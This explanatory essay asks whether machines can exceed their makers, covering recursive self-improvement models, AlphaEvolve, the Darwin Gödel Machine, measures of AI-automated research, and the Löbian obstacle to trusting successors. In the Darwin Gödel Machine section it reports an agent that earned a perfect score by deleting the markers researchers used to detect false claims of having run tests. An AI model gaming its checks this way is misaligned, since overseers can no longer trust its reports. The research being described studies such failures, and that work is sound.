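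The simulation succeeded because it could keep intermediate results. One of the needs was a full adder, which adds three binary digits to give a sum and a carry. Eight full adders in a row can add two eight-digit binary numbers, much as a person adds long numbers one column at a time. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shortened list of needs, the program did not find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. They compare this with Lenski's Avida experiment, where "equals" also depended on simpler steps.

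New circuits also made old ones obsolete. In some runs, the program found the logical operation "if … then" before it found "not", and used "if … then" as a part in dozens of other circuits until simpler parts replaced it. Sometimes one improvement removed the only use for a component, which in turn removed the only use for that component's own parts. Arthur and Polak compare this to the waves of destruction that the economist Joseph Schumpeter saw in industry, such as the end of carriage-making when people stopped travelling by horse.

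Arthur and Polak still contributed a great deal. They wrote the list of needs, and each need specified the right output for every input, so the program had to find a way to add but was given the definition of addition. For the fastest result, they also chose intermediate needs that they already knew would help. The program did worse when those needs were random functions. In history, nobody wrote such a list in advance. People wanted radio for its own sake, and radio happened to supply parts for radar.

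Arthur and Polak also describe technology as a whole as self-producing, or "autopoietic", a word they borrow from Maturana and Varela. They add the major qualification that this holds only if one sets aside the human activity that creates new technologies. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) argues that technology evolves by combining existing parts and by putting newly discovered phenomena to use, and calls these mechanisms "not at all Darwinian". If he is right, the history of tools shows that natural selection is not the only process that can build complicated things out of simple ones, but it does not refute the claim that only living things evolve by natural selection.

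### One brain and a whole civilisation

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued against runaway machine intelligence on the grounds that invention is cumulative. Mind Matters reports a claim from his 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, as a limit on every intelligence. In the sentence Marks quotes in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, Chollet makes the narrower claim that a single human brain, "on its own", cannot design an intelligence greater than itself.

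Chollet's reason was that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, in which he writes that our intelligence is contained in our civilisation, that "we are our tools", and that our surroundings, rather than our brains, currently hold us back. As evidence, he pointed out that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a greater intelligence. He thought that civilisation as a whole might eventually produce superhuman AI, but that this AI would be no better able than a person to design something smarter than itself alone.

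Chollet's argument that billions of people have lived and none has designed a greater intelligence is weak. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum reply, objects that the same reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem. By 1900, billions of people had lived and none had flown an aeroplane. Hardly any of those people had tried to design an intelligence, and nobody had an electronic computer until the 1940s. Marks adds that a computer cannot design a greater intelligence either, but what human brains have failed to do is no evidence about computers.

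The words "on its own" also make the claim much less interesting. Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, spent nine months trying to make an electric toaster from raw materials. When he plugged it into the mains, it lasted about five seconds. If one person working from scratch can barely make a toaster, we learn little about minds from that person's failure to make an artificial one. A machine need not work alone either. An AI system can use the same libraries, instruments and software as its makers, and thousands of copies can work together.

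Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger. A person who grew up without language or teachers would not invent calculus, however good their brain. But brains matter too, as the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg found in 1931, when they took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their infant son. She never learned to speak. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control of the environment. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. If a modest difference between brains can matter that much in the same house, a machine with a better brain than ours might get much more out of the same civilisation.

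Yudkowsky also notes that Go programs had recently improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. AlphaGo Zero's makers relied on chips, mathematics and electricity supplied by the wider civilisation, as Chollet would expect.

The designer-limit claim therefore survives only as a claim about an isolated individual. Someone who had to start without inherited tools and knowledge could not build a machine that exceeded them at most intellectual tasks, and probably could not build a good lathe either. The claim already fails at some single tasks, such as Go, for a team that can draw on its civilisation, and even for the civilisation itself. Whether it fails at most intellectual tasks is still undecided.

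## AI systems that improve AI systems

A lathe can cut a better leadscrew than its own, but people still have to design the next lathe. A program that writes programs could take over some of the design work, including work on its own successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the means of improving itself or its successor. If a machine became better at this work than its makers, they might soon contribute very little to its progress.

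### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote the best-known argument about such a process in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

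The passage, which Gizmodo describes as a simple and elegant proof, leaves some things out. Good compares his machine with any one person, but no one person would build such a machine. Suppose a team of 500 engineers builds it. A machine better at design than each of them may still be worse than the whole team, and then it could not improve on their work. This gap is fairly easy to close, because many copies of the machine can work together.

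Getting from a better machine to an intelligence explosion is harder. The machine might design a slightly better successor, which might work ten times as long to find a smaller improvement. Good's conclusion holds only if each gain makes the next at least as easy, a premise he did not state. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow for this reason. Improvements may become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them, and research may have to wait for something that intelligence cannot supply.

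### What each gain does for the next

The simplest model of the process has one number, k. Each generation of machines designs the next, and each gain in ability is k times the previous gain. If the first gain is 10 points, the total after n generations is

10 + 10k + 10k² + … + 10kⁿ⁻¹

| Generations | Total gain, k = 0.8 | Total gain, k = 1 | Total gain, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
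| 5 | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 1,867 |

With k at 0.8, the total levels off at 50 points. With k at 1, it grows steadily, and with k at 1.2, it accelerates. Good assumes, without saying so, that k is at least 1. The three cases look similar at first, and people measure AI ability too roughly to tell them apart reliably after two generations.

Machines can exceed their creators without an explosion. If a team with an ability of 100 builds a machine of equal ability, later machines approach 150 even when k is 0.8. When k is 0.99, they gain 1,000 points before levelling off.

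The model leaves out how long each generation takes. If k is 1.2 but each generation takes twice as long as the last, the gain per year falls by 40 per cent with each generation. Economists therefore use a measure that accounts for how much research each improvement needs.

### The returns to research

Software becomes more efficient when it gets the same result with less computation. The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research people have put into it. For example, r is 1 if doubling the research doubles the efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency.

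Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gets r from a standard model of innovation:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is the research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The number β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research. The returns parameter is r = λ/β.

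Now suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r at 2, the next two take about 8½ and 6 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 41 months in total, so the model must break down before then. With r at 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With r at 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months.

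If gains are measured in doublings per year, r above 1 corresponds to k above 1. The match is not exact, because k is fixed in the simple model, while its equivalent here changes as progress speeds up or slows down. When r is below 1, progress keeps slowing but has no upper limit.

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it helps. Epoch AI estimates r at 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.1. At 0.83, the sixth doubling would take about twice as long as the first. In four other areas of software, including computer vision, Epoch AI's central estimates are above 1, but each rests on a single average rate of progress and none is statistically significant. For the whole US economy, economists had found about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when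 it repeated their calculation.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models. When they measured research by counting papers, r was above 1. They also measured it by OpenAI's growth. The company's computing grew roughly 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field about tripled. If computing counts for two-thirds of the research input and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96.

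Neither measure is very good. OpenAI uses ideas from university researchers, whose work does not appear in its staff numbers. Language models use a technique called residual connections that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think counting this outside research might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly.

A larger correction goes in the other direction, because researchers have to test ideas by running experiments, and better software does not automatically provide more computers. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input and stays fixed, only the remaining third benefits from automation. Ho and Whitfill then have to divide their estimates by three, which brings all of them below 1.

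### AlphaEvolve and its effect on its own models

Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, in May 2025. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a test that runs any version of the program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. It favours good versions but also keeps a variety.
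3. Google's Gemini models read the prompt and propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions in the database and returns to step 2.

This is Ashby's method with a better source of candidates, because a language model has read enough code to make plausible suggestions.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. At Google, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

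AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. Training involves many matrix multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made the matrix multiplication code 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. DeepMind's researchers called such gains moderate and wrote that the feedback loop takes months.

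The gain was small because this code accounted for little of the training time. If making it 23 per cent faster saved 1 per cent of that time, it originally took up only about a twentieth. Even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5 per cent. To keep speeding up training, the system would have to find improvements in many other places.

DeepMind's engineers chose the problem, wrote the evaluator, and supplied the original code, the Gemini models and the computers. They also decided whether to use the results. AlphaEvolve found a solution that they had not found, so it exceeded them at this one task in designing a successor.

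In 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, tried six newer models on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. The models started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

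*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, but people still have to pick the rest. Volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements to the speedrun by the 78th record, so METR's test was demanding. How much such agents add to AI research depends on how quickly better models become able to make harder improvements and on how many improvements remain.

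### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

AlphaEvolve improves other programs but doesn't change its own code. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built a system that does, the Darwin Gödel Machine. They named it after Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change was useful. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

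The system consists of coding agents, which are programs that give a language model instructions and tools for finding and fixing faults in software. The first agent had only two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, usually one with a high score or few offspring. A language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make the change. The system runs the new agent on a set of programming tests and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

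After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had improved their own tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

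Two comparisons show how much self-improvement and the archive of old agents each mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, so that better agents could not help build their successors, the best SWE-bench score was about 39 per cent. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, the best score was about 23 per cent. Letting improved agents make the changes therefore accounted for roughly 11 of the 30 points gained, and keeping old versions mattered even more. Some of the best agents descended from mediocre ones that a stricter system would have thrown away.

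The language model inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. Zhang and colleagues supplied the first agent, the tests, the rules for choosing parent agents, and about $22,000 of computing for a SWE-bench run. The system improved the code around a model that other people had built, so it could not keep improving for long without a better model.

The improvement also depended on scores that accurately measured the intended behavior. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

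Schmidhuber and colleagues built a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, later in 2025. They found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system judges an agent by its descendants' scores as well as its own. This matters for k because k depends on whether an agent is better at producing improvements, not on how well it does its ordinary work.

Getting better at programming makes an agent better at editing itself, because editing itself is programming, but getting better at reviewing scientific papers does not. To address this weakness, Zhang and a new group of colleagues made the procedure for changing the agent part of the agent's own program in *Hyperagents* (2026), so that the agent could rewrite the procedure too. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, and these additions also helped in fields other than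 those where the agents had developed them. People still chose the tasks and supplied the scores, the language models and the computing power.

### How much AI research AI now does

These systems work on narrow tasks whose results can be tested quickly. AI companies also report how much their models contribute to ordinary research, but outsiders cannot check most of the figures. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

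Anthropic's R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use. At AL4, the model "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

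According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, the index will be too high.

The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of progress. If cheap AI labour lets a company run many small experiments it would otherwise have skipped, Claude's share rises even if the important results arrive no sooner.

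In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

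The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report showing how heavily the company's researchers use AI. By his reading, the median researcher's daily AI cost rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers find AI useful, since they presumably have other uses for the computing power, but it is little evidence of how much faster they make discoveries.

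Anthropic has tested research ability more directly. Its *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the papers in a standard test in 2024, and of nearly all of them fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than finding one, because somebody has already chosen the question and supplied the code.

In a more open-ended experiment in April 2026, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents a problem in AI safety and let them form hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week. But they cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so the comparison still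 favours them. Anthropic chose a problem with a clear score, which made it easier for the agents to learn from their attempts.

Agents have done worse when experts judged their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the experiment tests whether an agent can judge what would count as a convincing answer, which scored benchmarks leave out.

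Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, even though Claude leads a large share of the work. This can happen when AI speeds up only part of a project. Suppose half of a project's time is spent writing code and half is spent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

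*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not show how far companies have automated their research. It suggests tracking other measures, such as capital's share of spending on AI research. A company that was replacing researchers with machines would spend more on computers relative to salaries.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

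return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at about 1. They estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's index by about 6.5 points. The product exceeds 1 only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition the upgrade would have to speed up Anthropic's research by at least 15 per cent.

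They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. The estimate starts from early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Models then gained about 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. An increase of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, is roughly a factor of four.

At this rate, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, equivalent to k in the simple model. A 10-point gain would lead to another of 5.6 points, then one of 3.2, and the total would level off at about 23. The loop would more than double the effect of any improvement, but it would not sustain itself.

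The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would lower k to about 0.28. But the benefit seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, k would be about 1.1, and progress would already be accelerating by itself. Nobody has measured how the gain was spread over those points.

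In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, call the paper's calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a slight feedback effect to fully autonomous progress. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent already counts under the weaker definition.

An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one becomes free, the total cost of training only halves, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to help more with tasks that people can check quickly. For the same reason, models could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work that is harder to judge.

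### Diminishing returns, data and hardware

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, economists found that doubling the density of computer chips at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

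This example shows that diminishing returns are real, but it does not show that r is below 1. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. If the chips had been doing the research, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problem. Eth and Davidson (2025) likewise argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

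Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. For example, chess programs gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that steady growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning, because a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one.

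Most abilities have no agreed scale, however, and Ho and Whitfill concede part of Thorstad's point. In the usual models, better software gives a company more AI researchers rather than smarter ones, but endless copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would achieve little. If r measured growth in intelligence instead of efficiency, it might be much lower, but it might also be higher, because one brilliant researcher can achieve more than many ordinary ones.

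A related objection is that research needs computers for experiments as well as researchers. Economists often represent this with a formula in which L is the amount of research labour and K the amount of computing, each set to 1 today:

research speed = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the less one input can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and L becomes infinite, L^ρ falls to zero and the speed becomes (½)^(−5), or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit, roughly 30, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Even with that ceiling, a 30-fold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into four months. The ceiling is 2 if ρ is −1 and 1,024 if ρ is −0.1, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

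In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine could improve explosively if its ability to improve itself grew faster than the difficulty of doing so. Benthall focuses on prediction, which most intelligent behaviour requires. He argues that even a perfect reasoner can get only so much from a given set of data, so once a program is close to that limit, rewriting it does not help. It then needs more data or better hardware, and it cannot get either by reasoning alone.

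Benthall is right that such a limit exists, but he does not show that today's programs are close to it. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Programs were therefore very far from the limit in 2019 and may still be.

Machines can also get more data by running experiments. In mathematics and programming, they can generate problems and check the answers, and this checking avoids the collapse that follows when models train on their own unfiltered text. Better models bring in more money, which companies can spend on data and computers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add to the software loop, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even when neither could alone.

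In these replies, the process also depends on work in the physical world, which is slower. A program can rewrite itself in minutes, but a data centre takes years to build and needs land, electricity and permission. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Hardware could also limit what better software achieves. There is evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

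capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. An AI system that produced brilliant new algorithms would then have to wait for larger computers to use them. But companies have been expanding their computing power very quickly, so researchers have had good reason to look for algorithms that work well on a large scale. If the expansion stopped, they and their machines might start finding algorithms that make better use of the computers they already have.

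## What a creator can know and check about a more capable machine

If machines designed their successors, people would have to judge work that they could not have done themselves. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued about this situation in the journal *Science* in 1960 with Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned to beat him.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, appeared in May. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody hasn't put in, because people concluded from it that a machine must always stay under its maker's control. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. His main evidence was checkers programs such as Samuel's.

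Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but he worried that they would understand it too late. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

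This was becoming a practical matter. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 in 1961.

Samuel replied in September that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing "which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). The version of this passage in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

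The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel was writing about where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener about whether people can foresee and correct what it does. As Samuel would say, the bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner told it to do, but the owner still goes bankrupt. Wiener did not think the machine needed a will to cause harm. He compared it to the literal-minded magic of folk tales, and warned people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

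Samuel's reply applies to his checkers program, because he wrote its learning rule, but knowing the rule did not help him beat the program.

Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that the checkers machines had escaped the completely effective control of their maker. Samuel could not foresee their moves, but he could switch off the computer at any time, and a lost game did him no harm. Wiener's argument is much stronger for machines whose actions are too fast to interrupt and impossible to undo.

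Samuel never changed his mind about the danger. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and largely unjustified. But he agreed with Wiener that machines would do more and more of what people do, and he expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them.

### An intelligence scale made of ordinals

Neither man defined what it would mean to know a machine completely. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) defines this and proves that one agent can know another in this sense only if it ranks higher on a certain scale of intelligence.

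The scale consists of ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The smallest ordinal greater than all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω, which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs. Each program represents the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal represented by the programs it prints.

| What the program prints | Ordinal |
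|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The program for 1 | 2 |
| The programs for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, forever | ω |
| The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, forever | ω·2 |

A program is valid only if everything it prints is valid. A program that prints itself is not valid, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself. No program can print all the valid programs and nothing else, because it would then be valid and would have to print itself, which no valid program can do.

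Going from ω + 1 to ω + 2 is routine, but reaching ω·2 takes more thought because someone has to notice the pattern and write a loop that produces the whole sequence. Alexander conjectures that each jump of this kind requires more intelligence than the one before. He defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose programs the agent *knows* to be valid. An agent that knew only the programs for 0, 1 and 2 to be valid would have an intelligence of 3.

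Alexander's agents are highly idealised. They know every logical consequence of what they know, and nothing they know is false. They have unlimited time, no contact with the world, and nothing to do but list theorems. To apply the measure to real systems, he imagines ordering them to state only facts in a certain mathematical language and then cutting off their senses. He admits that some might state falsehoods or fall silent, and he gives ordinals only to the well-behaved ones.

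### Why endorsement only works downwards

Alexander says that agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows that B is truthful and also knows programs that list what B knows. He proves that A must then have a higher intelligence than B:

1. A knows B's code, so A knows of a program P that prints exactly the programs B knows to be valid.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P prints is valid.
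3. A program is valid if everything it prints is valid, so A knows that P is valid.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those B knows, and that ordinal is B's intelligence.
5. A therefore knows a valid program for B's intelligence, so A's own intelligence must be higher.

For example, if B recognises only the programs for 0, 1 and 2, P prints those three programs and stands for 3. A knows that P is valid, so A's intelligence is at least 4.

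It follows that no agent can totally endorse itself, which the logician William Reinhardt had already proved. A chain in which each agent totally endorses the next must also end, because a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number, such as a million, leaving at most a million more steps. This result holds even if ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence, since only the proof uses them.

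### Whether the theorem rules out an intelligence explosion

Alexander uses these results to argue for scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code. If the designer wants the new machine to be intelligent, it will also design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then totally endorse the new machine, and so be the more intelligent of the two. Alexander cites Kurt Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", because they have only those he gave them. This is the designer-limit argument with the added assumption that creators know everything about what they have given.

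That assumption often fails, even for very simple programs. In 1990, anyone could have written a one-line program that printed Fermat's Last Theorem. The author would have known all of the code but not that the theorem was true, because Andrew Wiles did not complete his proof until 1994. A developer who holds a trained model's parameters has the same problem with an enormous number of claims. She can run the model on any question, but having the parameters does not let her know which answers are true. With today's language models, she knows that some are false. Alexander's argument equates trying to make a machine truthful with knowing that it is truthful.

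He also considers the objection that a machine goes on learning after its designer has finished. He replies that at any given moment the machine will have made only finitely many observations, and somebody could tell the designer what they were. But the designer would then have all the machine's data. The engineers behind a language model have not read everything it learned from, so comparing the model with engineers who had would tell us little about the actual engineers.

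Alexander exempts joint design. If two systems each write part of a third and hide their parts from each other, neither knows the whole code, and the third may be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. Large AI systems fit the exemption without any secrecy, since no engineer knows all the code. The exemption is less helpful if the creator is the whole team, because the team has all the code. But the team still doesn't know that the model is truthful.

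The measure also ignores speed. An agent that needs a trillion years to recognise a program scores as high as one that needs a second, if both eventually recognise the same programs. A creator could therefore rank above a machine and still do worse than it at every task with a deadline.

Alexander's theorem tells us more about trust than about design. If a machine does rank above its creator on his scale, the creator cannot both have its complete code and know for certain that it is truthful. People can still build such a machine, but they cannot fully vouch for it. (Legg's theorem on predictors sets a similar limit, since above some complexity nobody can prove that a predictor is as general as it is.)

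### Löb's theorem and self-improving machines

A machine that designs its own successor also has to decide whether to trust it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors cannot write realistically about characters much more intelligent than themselves. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well. An agent therefore needs a general reason to expect that whatever a more capable successor does will be good, because it cannot work out everything the successor will do.

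Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The parent and the successor both use the same formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic with some facts about the world. To approve the successor, the parent would like to prove:

if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. His theorem applies to any system T that contains enough arithmetic, and to any statement S:

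if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S

The parent can therefore prove that a proof of an action's safety would be reliable only if the parent can already prove that the action is safe. It cannot prove that proofs in T are reliable for every statement, because that would include false statements such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and an agent using T could prove anything.

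Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). As with Alexander's agents, a parent can approve only a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust one that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈, but after a hundred generations the line reaches T₀ and stops.

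The successor is weaker only in the assumptions it uses for proofs. An agent that uses T₉₉ might run a thousand times faster than its parent, have far more knowledge, and outperform it at almost any practical task. A machine meant to redesign itself a million times could also start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which is easy to define. The obstacle therefore doesn't rule out machines that exceed their creators at most intellectual tasks. It is mainly a problem for building a machine that improves itself indefinitely and proves at every step that the next version is safe.

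Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted every generation to use the same rules. One of their methods replaces the fixed number of levels with an unspecified one, so that the rules look the same from one generation to the next. They wrote that their methods only partly solved the underlying puzzles.

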